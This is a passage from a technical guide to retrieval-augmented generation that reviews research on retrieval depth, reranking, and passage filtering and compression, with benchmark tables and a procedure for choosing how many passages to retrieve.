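Jiang and colleagues proposed moving some of the work from the retriever to the generator. They grouped related Wikipedia articles into units averaging about 4,000 tokens, which reduced the collection from 22 million passages to 600,000 units. The first result then contained the answer for 71.7% of questions, up from 52.2%. The comparison flatters long units, because each holds about 30 times as much text, and the paper's introduction attributes the lower figure to an older retriever. Prompt length gives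 a fairer comparison:

| Unit | Number supplied | Tokens in the prompt | Questions with the answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | 100 | 14,000 | 89.9% |
| Passage | 200 | 28,000 | 91.3% |
| Document | 10 | 34,000 | 88.1% |
| Grouped documents | 4 | 25,000 | 86.3% |
| Grouped documents | 8 | 50,000 | 88.5% |

Short passages found more answers with less text. But in a test on 200 questions, the generator was more accurate with long units, even though they contained the answer less often. For every unit size, accuracy peaked at an intermediate number of units, which was between 100 and 200 for passages, 5 and 10 for documents, and 4 and 8 for groups. The best prompts had around 30,000 tokens. These figures come from 2024 models, so accuracy may now peak at higher numbers.

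Long units may help because they keep a fact together with the text that explains it. In *AuthTrace*, two search systems each found 95.1% of the evidence for questions that needed one document. The system that supplied whole articles scored 78.6, and the one that supplied selected segments scored 73.0. But with GPT-4.1-mini and questions that needed three or more documents, the system that supplied selected segments led by 11.4 points, although both found almost the same share of the evidence.

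A system can also search with short passages and supply longer ones. Jiang and colleagues scored each long unit by its best-matching 512-token piece, which gave the 71.7% above. When they instead used a single embedding for each whole unit, from a different model designed for long text, the result was 23.4%.

### Recall that a large k gives for free

If a collection is small or the answer appears in many places, even random passages will often include it. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, correct for this. For a collection of N passages, of which R are relevant to the question, the probability that k random passages include at least one relevant passage is:

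P(chance) = 1 − C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)

When the collection is large, P(chance) is close to 1 − e^(−kR/N). The bits-over-random measure is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the retriever's success rate to P(chance). A score of 0 means the retriever does no better than chance, and each extra bit doubles the ratio.

Suppose a help centre has N = 200 passages, and R = 8 of them answer a typical question. A random selection of k = 50 passages would include at least one of the 8 about 90% of the time, so a retriever with 95% recall at 50 is only slightly better than chance. Repantis and colleagues suggest watching for kR/N between 3 and 5, where a random selection would include a relevant passage at least 95% of the time.

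An extreme test used 11,314 newsgroup posts, with about 572 counted as relevant to each question. At k = 100, BM25's success rate was 100%, but random selection would have scored nearly as high. A language model's accuracy on a classification task fell from 66% with ten posts to 50% with a hundred, or eight fewer correct answers out of 50. BM25's near-zero score relative to chance does not show why the model got those answers wrong.

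Most large collections are far from this zone. With 10,000 passages, two of them relevant, and k = 10, kR/N is only 0.002. The measure is also a poor guide to the best k, because it falls by about one bit each time k doubles unless recall rises. In the invented example at the start of this section, going from 5 to 20 passages would lower the measure by about 1.7 bits in a large collection, even though overall accuracy rises.

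### Letting depth vary with the question

Supplying the same number of passages for every question can give simple questions too much text and complex ones too little. In *AuthTrace*, ten passages from an ordinary embedding search contained 91.0% of the evidence for questions that needed one document, 54.9% for those that needed two, and 31.9% for those that needed three or more. The correctness scores for these groups were 72.8, 43.0 and 32.7. Harder reasoning explains only part of this drop. When the prompt contained only the gold evidence, the score fell much less, from 81.6 for one document to 69.8 for three or more.

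A system could therefore use a small k for simple lookups and a larger one for comparisons and summaries, but recognising the type of question before the search is difficult. Wu and colleagues suggest estimating how many documents each question needs and choosing a search system accordingly, but their comparison used the known number rather than an estimate. Some recent rerankers adjust both the number of passages they keep and the order.

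The possible gain is hard to estimate. In Andreev's test, Grok answered 21 of the 89 questions correctly under all 22 configurations, 15 under none and 53 under only some. Those 53 leave room for improvement, but choosing the best configuration after seeing the answers also counts answers that were correct by chance.

### A procedure for choosing k

Andreev warns that the point where accuracy levels off depends on the system, the data and the way the prompt is built. A team can find it for its own system as follows:

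1. **Collect questions.** Take several hundred from real users and set some aside for a final check.
2. **Measure recall.** Run the retriever once at the largest affordable depth, label which passages hold the evidence, and calculate recall at each smaller k. For questions that need several facts, count a success only when all the evidence is there. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* used this stricter measure, and for its longest inputs chose a k that kept it at 90% or more on separate development questions. In a small collection, compare recall with chance.
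3. **Measure accuracy at about five depths**, such as 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50, with the same questions and the prompt intended for release. Check that the longest prompts reach the model uncut.
4. **Separate the questions with and without the evidence**, as in the example at the start of this section. If accuracy with the evidence present stays level as k grows, the model tolerates the extra text. If it falls, a smaller k or a better selection of passages should help.
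5. **Compare the depths question by question**, and choose the smallest k that is not clearly worse than the best.
6. **Confirm the choice on the questions set aside.** Repeat the test after changing the model, the retriever or the passage size.

The score in step 3 should measure whether answers are correct. In *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (2026), a small local model's answers became less faithful to the passages when k rose above 10, but a score based on the answer's similarity to the question hardly changed.

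For step 5, suppose raising k from 10 to 20 corrects 26 of 400 answers and makes 16 others wrong. Accuracy rises by 2.5 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.7 to 5.7, so the team can't conclude that the larger k is better. They could keep k at 10 or test more questions.

When two amounts of retrieved text give similar results, token use can settle the choice. Andreev reports using 14,900 tokens per correct answer with 8,000 tokens of retrieved text and 26,700 with 16,000. The larger size gave five more correct answers and used about 806,000 more tokens in total, or roughly 161,000 for each extra correct answer, which is far more than either average.

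## Reranking passages before the model reads them

A small k keeps noise out of the prompt but loses any evidence that the retriever ranked too low. Reranking is meant to move that evidence up. The retriever supplies a longer list, called the candidate pool, and a slower model rescores it before the system keeps the top k passages.

### How rerankers score passages

A cross-encoder, the usual kind of reranker, takes the question and the passage as one text. Every word of the question can then affect how the model processes every word of the passage, so a single sentence about who won the Millennium Falcon can affect the passage's score even when the rest of the passage would dilute it in an embedding. The model must run once per candidate, so a pool of 50 requires 50 runs for each question.

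monoT5, a widely used cross-encoder, outputs "true" or "false" for each pair, and the probability of "true" is the score. A general language model can do the same job from a prompt that asks whether the passage is relevant. Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?*, use:

score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

Such scores can fail without any error message. Ghosh and Chatterjee first read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", although the prompt asked for lower-case answers. Correcting the capitals raised the ranking score from 0.24 to 0.55. That score is nDCG@10, which starts from this sum over the top ten ranks:

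DCG@10 = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

Here relᵢ is the relevance grade of the passage at rank i, and a relevant passage counts for more near the top. Dividing the sum by its best possible value gives nDCG@10, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

A pointwise reranker scores one passage at a time. A pairwise reranker compares passages in pairs, which takes up to 1,225 comparisons for 50 candidates. A listwise reranker puts many passages into one prompt and has a language model rank them all. When the list is too long for one prompt, the model typically ranks the bottom 20 passages, then moves up ten places and ranks the 20 there, repeating until it reaches the top. Because these groups overlap, a good passage can climb from the bottom of the list to the top. With 50 candidates this takes four prompts, and the model processes each passage 1.6 times on average.

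### Gains in final answers

In the 2025 test by Cuconasu and colleagues described earlier, reranking 25 passages and keeping the top five raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy by 8.1 points when BM25 retrieved the passages, but by only 0.5 points when BGE, a stronger retriever, did.

The main reason is probably that BM25 leaves more evidence between ranks 6 and 25, which is all a reranker can add to the top five. Ghosh and Chatterjee found the same pattern in ranking scores. One reranker added 0.197 to nDCG@10 after BM25 and 0.013 after the embedding retriever E5. Replacing BM25 with E5, without reranking, added about 0.23, so a team with a weak retriever should consider replacing it before adding a reranker.

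Passage order may also have masked part of the gain from reranking BGE's results. When Cuconasu and colleagues shuffled the five passages, reranking raised accuracy from 68.4% to 71.0%, although the differences between orders were not statistically significant. Reranking also raises distractors in the ranking along with evidence, as described earlier.

Reranking helps much more when the questions are hard and the first search is poor. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested reranking on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 questions that an AI agent must answer through many searches. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, received five passages per search. Reranking the top 50 passages raised its accuracy from 57.2% to as much as 68.9% with BM25, and from 41.7% to 56.8% with Qwen3-Embed-8B, an embedding retriever. BM25 worked better because the agent wrote keyword queries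 full of exact phrases in quotation marks. The size of the gain therefore depends on how well the retriever suits the queries, not on its type alone.

Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026), in *Rerank Before You Reason*, used the same questions to compare reranking with longer reasoning. In this part of their test, gpt-oss-120b was both the agent and a listwise reranker. The table gives its accuracy and the average time per question on their hardware:

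| Agent's reasoning effort | No reranking | Top 20 reranked | Top 50 reranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28.2% (0.8 s) | 36.9% (4.0 s) | 42.7% (15.2 s) |
| Medium | 40.4% (9.0 s) | 54.0% (16.3 s) | 58.0% (60.0 s) |
| High | 51.2% (184.7 s) | 59.0% (168.3 s) | 63.4% (150.7 s) |

The agent did better at medium effort with 50 reranked candidates than at high effort without reranking, and took about a third of the time. At high effort, reranking saved time, partly because the agent searched less often. A small cross-encoder with 0.6 billion parameters gave most of the benefit. It raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 41.4% to 52.9%, while listwise reranking by gpt-oss-20b itself raised it to 56.0%.

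Better rankings do not always give better answers. *EncouRAGe* (2025) tested two rerankers on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. Ranking scores rose in almost every case, but answers improved meaningfully on only two datasets, and the system took two to four times as long to run.

A pointwise reranker can also fail on questions that need several facts, because the passage with the second fact may look irrelevant until the reader knows the first. *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that reranking usually helped on such questions but sometimes gave worse results than retrieval alone, and suggests this problem as a cause of the worse results.

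### What a reranker cannot fix

A reranker cannot recover a passage that the first search missed. When Sharifymoghaddam and Lin searched once with each original question, the top ten results contained 20.8% of the evidence documents. Reranking only those ten left the figure unchanged with every reranker, because it changed only their order. Reranking the top 50 raised the share in the top ten to as much as 34.4%.

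A reranker can also discard evidence that the search found, for instance because its input is cut short. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) tested current rerankers on long German documents. With Qwen3 Embedding 8B as the retriever, nDCG@10 was 0.550 before reranking. Voyage Rerank 3, a commercial model, lowered it to 0.455 when the documents were cut to 1,024 tokens and raised it to 0.656 when the limit was 8,192. With a much weaker retriever, reranking helped even at 1,024 tokens.

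Rerankers may also perform poorly on unfamiliar text. Many are trained on MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions. In *SciRet* (2026), one of these rerankers lowered precision at 5 from 60.0% to 40.4% on scientific text. Meng and colleagues found a similar problem with unfamiliar queries. Rank1, which writes out its reasoning before it scores a passage, treated the separate keywords "radiation" and "protein" as one phrase and misjudged the passage. Rank1 had no clear advantage over rerankers that do not reason.

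Errors that the reranker and the generator share matter most for robustness. Both respond to whether a passage seems to answer the question, so a passage that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. For example, the *One Piece* passage that distracted all seven generators had come through a reranker. A listwise reranker might detect that this passage gives a later date if a passage about the earlier broadcast were in the same prompt, but a pointwise reranker can't compare the two because it scores each passage separately.

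### When a larger pool lowers quality

A larger pool raises the best quality reranking can achieve, but the actual quality can fall. Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *Drowning in Documents*, tested pools of up to 5,000 documents with three retrievers and eight datasets, three of them from businesses. Rerankers mostly helped with fewer than 100 candidates. With more, the share of gold documents in the top ten usually fell, often below what the embedding retriever achieved alone.

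The exception was BM25 on the business data, where larger pools kept helping. But the embedding retrievers were nearly twice as effective there to begin with.

For a claim about children in Gabon with a rare syndrome, for example, a Cohere reranker preferred a document that included a description of a combined sink and dishwasher. Jacob and colleagues picked such cases from queries where the larger pool had made results worse, so these examples don't show how common the failure is.

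One likely cause is that a larger pool contains more irrelevant passages that the reranker scores far too high. If the reranker makes this error on one passage in 500, a pool of 50 contains 0.1 such passages on average, but a pool of 5,000 contains ten, enough to fill the top ten. Jacob and colleagues suspect that rerankers handle plainly unrelated text badly because they train on too few irrelevant passages, most of which a retriever had already selected. They cite one model family that used 16,384 random irrelevant passages to train its embedding model and four to train its reranker.

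Listwise reranking with GPT-4o-mini held up better as the pool grew. But in up to 19% of calls on one dataset, the model returned no usable order, almost always because it judged none of the passages relevant.

In the first version of their paper, Jacob and colleagues wrote that recall falls "precipitously" with large pools. Their abstract, revised in July 2025, instead describes a gradual decline that can eventually do harm.

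Later tests mostly use smaller pools, and they agree that the benefit runs out:

- Meng and colleagues measured accuracies of 63.1%, 67.4% and 68.9% with 10, 20 and 50 candidates from BM25, reranked by monoT5.
- In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), final answers stopped improving or got worse beyond about 30 candidates on one dataset and 40 on another.
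- Going from 50 to 100 candidates brought in only eight more known relevant results in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026). It roughly doubled the cost without a clear gain.

In *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, Huo, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) reranked up to 1,000 candidates per query and examined 1,000 queries individually. As the candidate pool grew, rankings kept improving for some queries, levelled off early for others and got worse for others. Choosing the best pool size for each query in hindsight would have improved rankings by more than 7% with a fifth of the candidates. When the candidates came from SPLADE, a stronger retriever than BM25, the best pool size averaged about 20.

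Huo and colleagues also tried to predict the best pool size. Most standard predictors of query difficulty did not help. Having GPT-4o-mini grade the first ten results worked better, and cut the average pool after BM25 from 1,000 to 331 with no loss of quality. The ten extra judgments per query offset part of that saving.

None of these later tests gives a 2026 commercial reranker thousands of candidates, so it is unclear whether the newest rerankers still fail as those of 2024 did. Stronger language models rerank better. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), which tests how well models find papers that could inspire a research project, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the best results of the six models compared.

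### Ranking by usefulness to the generator

Rerankers usually learn to predict relevance, but a generator may not use the passages ranked most relevant. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, measured each passage's influence by removing passages in different combinations and recording how the probability of the answer changed. The generator often ignored the top-ranked passage or relied mainly on a lower one, in some setups for more than 70% of questions. This is not always a fault, since a model can ignore a passage because another one states the same fact.

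*Rank4Gen* learns from the quality of the answers instead. Fan, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave seven generators different sets of passages in different orders, and a language model ranked the answers. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to pick out relevant passages. They then trained it, given a description of the generator, to prefer the sets that had led to good answers over those that had led to bad ones. The finished model returns an ordered set of passages and determines how many to include.

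The table shows average F1 over five question sets. All the rerankers in it were trained on the same questions, and the pointwise one always passed ten passages to the model.

| Generator | Embedding search only | Pointwise reranker | Set selection, trained on relevance | Rank4Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 45.5 | 45.8 | 46.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.8 | 38.8 | 41.5 | 43.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7 | 39.1 | 45.4 | 47.4 |
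| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 19.9 | 23.1 | 35.3 | 37.4 |

Rank4Gen beats set selection trained on relevance by 1.1 to 2.1 points, and by less than one point when only exact matches count. For three of the four generators, switching from a fixed top ten to a selected set brought a larger gain than this. The weakest generator gained the most from the switch, perhaps because it performs poorly with ten passages.

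The gains also depend on the questions. With Qwen3-8B, F1 on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 23.0 with embedding search to 55.9 with Rank4Gen. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, F1 went from 75.6 to 75.3.

The evidence for tailoring the ranking to each generator is weaker. Fan and colleagues tested two generators not used in training, with and without a description of the generator. On BrowseComp-Plus, the description raised F1 from 49.0 to 50.9 for Ministral-3-14B but left it at 63.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

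*Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) compared rerankers on long-form questions. Rank4Gen was best at avoiding repeated information, but its passages complemented each other least, which could hurt answers that combine several facts.

A reranker can also be trained to judge whether a passage answers the question. This is easier to try than Rank4Gen because it needs no data from the generator. For questions about tables, *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* found that such a reranker put the right item first 50% to 57% of the time, against 17% to 18% for embedding models of the same size. The improvement might come from using a cross-encoder rather than from training it to judge answerability. The comparison also measures only rankings, not the quality of the generated answers.

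### Choosing the pool and the cutoff

A team can estimate the most reranking could add before adopting it. Suppose the retriever's top 5 passages contain the answer for 60% of questions and its top 50 for 85%. Reranking the 50 and keeping 5 can then gain at most 25 points. If reranking raises the 60% to 72%, a better reranker could help only with the 13% of questions whose answer is among the 50 candidates but still ranked below the top 5. For the other 15%, the answer is not among the candidates.

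The candidate pool often limits results more than the reranker does. The reranked systems in *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) reached 83% to 89% of the best possible top-ten score for their pools. Its best system drew candidates from both word-based and embedding search, and improved mainly because this pool held more of the evidence. Combining the two searches takes little compute. In *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026), recall at 5 was 58.7% with embeddings alone and 72.6% with an equal mix of embedding and BM25 scores.

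Reranking about 20 candidates is a reasonable start after a strong retriever, and 50 after a weaker one. Going to 100 makes sense only if recall is clearly higher at 100 than at 50 and the final answers also improve. Teams should measure both on their own documents and check that the reranker's input limit covers a whole passage.

Keeping some of the retriever's score may also help. *RidgeRank* (2026) mixed it with the cross-encoder's score on 24 sets of visual documents, such as scanned pages. The cross-encoder alone was never the best choice and scored 1.5 points lower on average than the best mix, which typically gave the cross-encoder 80% of the weight.

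The cutoff k needs retesting after a reranker is added, because reranking moves the evidence higher in the list. In Cuconasu and colleagues' reranked results, the share of questions with a relevant passage soon levelled off as k increased, while precision kept falling. They concluded that using more than ten passages was not worthwhile for their models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. A leading model of late 2026 can handle more, but each extra passage from a reranked list is less likely to contain anything new.

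## Filtering and compressing passages

A reranker changes the order of the passages, but a system that keeps the top five still gives the model five, even if only one is useful. A filter can drop whole passages or compress them by keeping only some of their sentences or words. This removes noise but sometimes also removes evidence.

### When a filter pays for itself

In an invented example, the retriever finds the needed passage for 85% of questions, and the model answers 80% of those correctly. If answers from memory don't count, accuracy is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. A filter then keeps 95% of the needed passages and removes enough distractors to raise reading accuracy to 88%:

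0.85 × 0.95 × 0.88 = 0.71

Now suppose that every question needs two passages, the retriever finds both for 85% of questions, and the filter keeps each one independently with a probability of 95%:

0.85 × 0.95² × 0.88 = 0.675

The same filter now does slight harm. In general, it helps only if

rⁿ > a / a′

where r is the share of needed passages that the filter keeps, n is the number of passages a question needs, and a and a′ are the reading accuracy before and after filtering. Here a / a′ is 0.909, so the filter must keep more than 90.9% of needed passages when a question needs one, 95.3% when it needs two and 96.9% when it needs three.

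A filter must keep more of the needed passages when the generator is strong, because filtering then improves accuracy less. If filtering can raise reading accuracy only from 93% to 95%, the filter must keep at least 97.9% of needed passages to avoid lowering overall accuracy, even when each question needs just one passage.

The requirement is looser if the model can answer some questions from memory. If it can answer 20% of questions correctly without the evidence, the two-passage system scores 0.710 without the filter and 0.722 with it, so the filter now helps. However, the independence assumption may overstate the filter's benefit, because a filter, like a pointwise reranker, can misjudge the passage containing the second fact.

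### Testing whether the text supports the answer

The filter that Yoran and colleagues built in 2023 works in three steps:

1. The model answers the question twice, once with the retrieved text and once without.
2. A small model trained to recognise entailment reads the retrieved text, the question and the answer based on that text. It estimates the probability that the text supports the answer.
3. If the probability is at least 50%, the system uses the answer based on the text. Otherwise it uses the closed-book answer. When the model breaks a question into smaller ones, the text must support every intermediate answer as well.

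The table shows the scores of Llama-2-13B on the five question sets:

| Question set | No passages | Top Google result | Top result, with test | Random passage | Random passage, with test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 56.0 | 39.9 | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 68.0 | 55.9 | 39.5 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
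| Fermi | 27.7 | 27.4 | 28.2 | 22.1 | 27.7 |

With random passages, the test restored the closed-book score on every set. With the top Google result, it prevented the losses on StrategyQA and Fermi, but it also removed two-thirds of the gain on 2WikiMQA, whose questions need several facts.

The entailment score poorly predicted when retrieval helped. On Natural Questions, retrieval raised accuracy by 11 points whether the score was low or high. On 2WikiMQA, 83.0% of questions had a score below one third, yet retrieval raised accuracy on them by 12 points.

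Yoran and colleagues examined cases where the entailment score was low but the retrieved text had led to a correct answer. In about half of them, the entailment model had made a mistake that a better model would avoid. In at least a third of the others, the text did not directly support the answer, perhaps because the generator had combined the text with information from its training. A stricter or more accurate entailment test would still reject such text.

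The method requires generating a second answer to every question and running the small model. Language models can also filter the retrieved documents. *MAIN-RAG* (2025), for example, uses several language-model agents to do this.

### Letting the model pick out its evidence

The generator can also filter passages itself. In the first version of their paper, Cao and colleagues tested a select-then-answer prompt with 11 models. The model first identifies the relevant passages, then answers from a second request containing only those. This had helped in earlier work with artificial noise, but it did not make the models more robust with real search results. Cao and colleagues suspect that the irrelevant passages a real retriever returns are harder to recognise. The method also needs two requests, and the first includes every passage, so it saves little or no computation.

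A different two-step prompt did improve robustness. The model first answered from memory, then received this draft along with all the passages in a second request. The draft probably made the answers more stable, but it also seemed to limit the accuracy a model could reach with retrieval.

Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant text instead of choosing passages. A new request then contained only the question and the copied text, so the model no longer had to work with a long prompt. They tested GPT-4o on two sets of questions from RULER, a benchmark for long prompts:

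| Prompt length (tokens) | QA1, direct | QA1, recited first | QA2, direct | QA2, recited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 90.4% | 92.2% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| 32,000 | 87.8% | 88.6% | 68.4% | 72.4% |
| 128,000 | 88.2% | 88.2% | 63.2% | 65.4% |

The largest gain was 4.0 points, at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the gain was zero on QA1 and 2.2 points on QA2, though it should be greatest there if recitation helped only by shortening the prompt. Copying the right text may also get harder as the prompt grows.

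Mistral-7B gained far more on school mathematics problems padded with essays. With 26,250 tokens of padding, its accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. But its accuracy also rose from 70.6% to 76.2% without padding, so restating the problem seems to help in itself.

In this method, the second request cannot recover anything the recitation missed. Du and colleagues left the open models out of their RULER results because failed recitations had pushed accuracy below the baseline. The published gains therefore apply to a model that copies reliably. The method is worth trying with a strong model and long prompts, but risky with a small model.

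*Chain-of-Note* (2023) keeps all the passages in view. The model writes a short note on each document before it answers, and what it does next depends on the documents:

- If a document answers the question, the model bases its answer on it.
- If a document only gives useful background, the model combines it with its own knowledge.
- If the documents don't help and the model doesn't know the answer, it says so.

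The researchers had GPT-4 write 10,000 examples of such notes and trained Llama-2-7B on them. Because every passage stays in the input, a bad note does less damage than a filter that removes a useful passage. However, the model has to generate extra text for every document.

Notes help only if the model judges relevance correctly and then acts on that judgement. The *MisleadQA* results give reason to doubt that models do either, although a note written just before the answer may influence the answer more than the separate check in that test did.

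### Telling the model to ignore noise

The simplest filter is an instruction. In 2023, Shi and colleagues found that instructions about irrelevant text, or worked examples containing it, could help models solve arithmetic problems. But worked examples can also make models more easily misled. Yoran and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on Natural Questions with a random passage added to each question. The model scored 28.2% when its worked examples had no passages, but only 17.2% when each example came with a good search result, apparently because those examples had taught it to rely on whatever text it received.

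*Lost in the Noise* tested newer models with a prompt format designed to help them find and use information in a large body of text. The average score changed by between −6.2% and +3.4% in seven of the nine combinations of model and noise. The other two combinations both involved DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose average score fell 27.4% with unrelated chat histories and rose 128% with hard negatives.

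That large gain is misleading, partly because the averages are harmonic means. The arithmetic mean rose from 26.8 to 33.2, and most of the rise came from two tests of attitudes such as a wish for self-preservation. On the three RAG datasets, the model's mean score fell from 18.4 to 17.1.

In the same breakdown, with hard negatives, the prompt raised the mean score on the RAG datasets by 4.4 points for the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 1.1 for Qwen3-4B. The paper concludes that prompting fails to improve robustness, which is fair for its benchmark as a whole but slightly too pessimistic for RAG with a capable model. A new prompt takes very little effort to test, so a team should try one before building a filter.

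*Lost in the Noise* also tested three "context engineering" methods, which use a language model to refine the prompt repeatedly, keep notes in an external memory, or organise the context into a playbook. None clearly improved robustness. They often removed only part of the noise, and sometimes discarded information needed for the task. The language model doing the cleaning reads the same noisy text, so the noise can mislead it too.

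### Keeping only some of the text

Compression works inside the passage. A 100-word passage may contain one useful sentence, and a filter that must keep or drop the whole passage can't separate that sentence from the rest. Three systems show the main approaches:

- **Selecting sentences or writing a summary.** *RECOMP* (2023) offers both. Its extractive compressor computes an embedding for each sentence and keeps a fixed number of those closest to the question. Its abstractive compressor writes a short summary for the question, or nothing if it finds nothing relevant.
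- **Removing tokens.** *LongLLMLingua* (2023) uses a language model to estimate how much the question changes the predictability of each token, and removes the tokens that matter least. The result can be ungrammatical but still readable for a model.
- **Labelling tokens and keeping sentences.** Chirkova, Formal and colleagues (2025), in *Provence*, trained a small model that reads the question and a passage together and gives each token a probability of being useful. The system keeps a sentence if more than half of its tokens pass a threshold, so it can keep anything from none of the passage to all of it.

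To make training data for Provence, Chirkova and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer questions from retrieved passages and cite the sentences it used. They labeled the cited sentences as the ones to keep. Asking for citations worked better than asking the model to list all relevant information, probably because a sentence can be relevant without helping to answer the question.

They then compared the compressors on seven question sets. Llama-2-7B answered from five passages, and a language model graded the answers. The table shows results for the settings that removed roughly half to two-thirds of the text, except for the summaries, which removed over 90%.

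| Question set | Full text | Provence | RECOMP, two sentences | RECOMP, summary | LongLLMLingua |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 71.8 | 72.4 | 68.2 | 66.9 | 68.5 |
| HotpotQA | 57.0 | 56.7 | 53.4 | 53.1 | 55.6 |
| TyDi QA | 73.9 | 70.5 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 65.5 |
| PopQA | 57.8 | 59.3 | 55.7 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| SyllabusQA (course information) | 52.9 | 49.8 | 42.7 | 38.1 | 45.1 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 80.7 | 80.6 | 78.4 | 68.2 | 77.3 |
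| RGB (news) | 93.5 | 94.4 | 94.9 | 90.7 | 83.3 |
| Average | 69.7 | 69.1 | 65.8 | 62.5 | 64.3 |

Provence removed 49% to 69% of the text and lost 0.6 points on average. It gained 1.5 points on PopQA but lost more than 3 on TyDi QA and SyllabusQA. Part of those losses may be due to chance, because a higher threshold removed more text yet scored better on both. The other compressors lost 4 to 7 points. LongLLMLingua scored below the full text on every set, even when it removed only a quarter to a third of the text. However, it was designed for prompts much longer than five passages, and its paper reported gains over the uncompressed prompts there.

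Even the best compressor in this test shortened the passages without raising average accuracy. This is weak evidence that compression protects against distractors, especially since Chirkova and colleagues deliberately chose an old generator that relies heavily on its passages.

Compressing the passages for one question on an older graphics processor took about 10 seconds with RECOMP's summaries, 4 with LongLLMLingua, 0.5 with Provence and 0.2 with RECOMP's sentence selection. Provence can also rerank and prune in the same run, so a system that replaces its existing reranker with Provence gets pruning with almost no extra computation. Halving the text made generation 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast for single questions and about twice as fast for large batches. LongLLMLingua has to compress the text again for every new question, so a system can't store the compressed text for reuse.

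Chirkova and colleagues give examples of how each method fails. For the question "what goes on the bottom of shepherd's pie", the retrieved passage says that in early cookery books the dish was lined with mashed potato, then describes similar pies from other places. LongLLMLingua removed the sentence with the answer and kept the descriptions of other pies. RECOMP's sentence selection, set to keep three sentences, kept the right one and two about other dishes. RECOMP's summary included the mashed potato but left out that this was how the pie was made in early cookery books, which could mislead readers about how it is made today.

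Selecting sentences can also break the links between them. RECOMP kept "It is roughly 250 times sweeter than sucrose" from a passage on sweeteners and placed that sentence before the one that identifies "it".

For a question about where the sweetness of fruit comes from, the pruner Provence kept an entire passage that is mostly about liquorice root, a South American shrub and hen eggs. The passage mentions only one fruit. Chirkova and colleagues count the decision as correct, but the passage could just as well count as a distractor that Provence failed to remove.

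In a test with planted sentences, Provence often missed those at the very beginning or end of a passage, because its training data had few examples in those positions. It also processes one passage at a time, so it cannot identify sentences that matter only in combination with another passage.

### Filtering inside the model

Another approach keeps the passages out of the prompt and filters them as lists of numbers. Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, retrieve three passages of up to 256 tokens and convert each token to a vector. A small added component, the gate, then gives each token a weight:

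weight of token j = μⱼ × σ(w · [cⱼ ; h] + b)

Here cⱼ is the token's vector, and h is the generator's internal state as it processes the question. The gate joins the two and multiplies them by learned weights w. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and μⱼ is a learned weight for the token's position. The system multiplies each vector by its weight, adds them up, rescales the sum and adds it to h. Training changes the added components but not the generator.

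The table compares average F1 scores on four question sets with those of ordinary RAG, where the passages go into the prompt:

| Generator | Ordinary RAG | ReFilter, trained on the same question set | ReFilter, trained on general data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.95 | 27.88 | 25.67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30.32 | 36.90 | 33.27 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.68 | 25.22 | 21.38 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34.26 | 37.10 | 34.18 |

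ReFilter gained 1.9 to 6.6 points when its training questions came from the same dataset as the test questions. Ordinary RAG had no such training, so some of that gain may come from learning the style of the expected answers. With general training data, ReFilter gained about 3 points with two generators and nothing with the other two. On five sets of medical questions, it gained 1.0 to 2.8 points on average.

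Chen and colleagues also replaced up to two-thirds of the retrieved text with unrelated medical text, and ReFilter lost less accuracy than the alternatives. But medical text is easy to tell apart from the answer to a general question, so this test is weak evidence of how well ReFilter handles passages that are on topic but don't answer the question. When whole passages were weighted instead of tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost only 1.1 points of its 6.5-point gain, which suggests that fine-grained filtering was not the main source of the improvement.

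ReFilter was slower than ordinary RAG for single questions (280 against 212 milliseconds) but faster in batches of 64 (129 against 159). It needed 675 MB to store the token vectors, and it works only with models whose internals a team can modify. It merges up to 768 token vectors into one, so it may work poorly for answers that must reproduce exact wording or figures.

### Is filtering inherently difficult?

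*Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (Liu, Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that these methods face a basic limit. It gives the example "Alice and Bob are running, Bob is exhausted. How does Bob feel?" To see that "exhausted" is relevant, a model has to connect at least three things: the word, the person it describes, and what the question asks about that person. But attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate words, compares tokens only in pairs, so a model must combine information over several layers.

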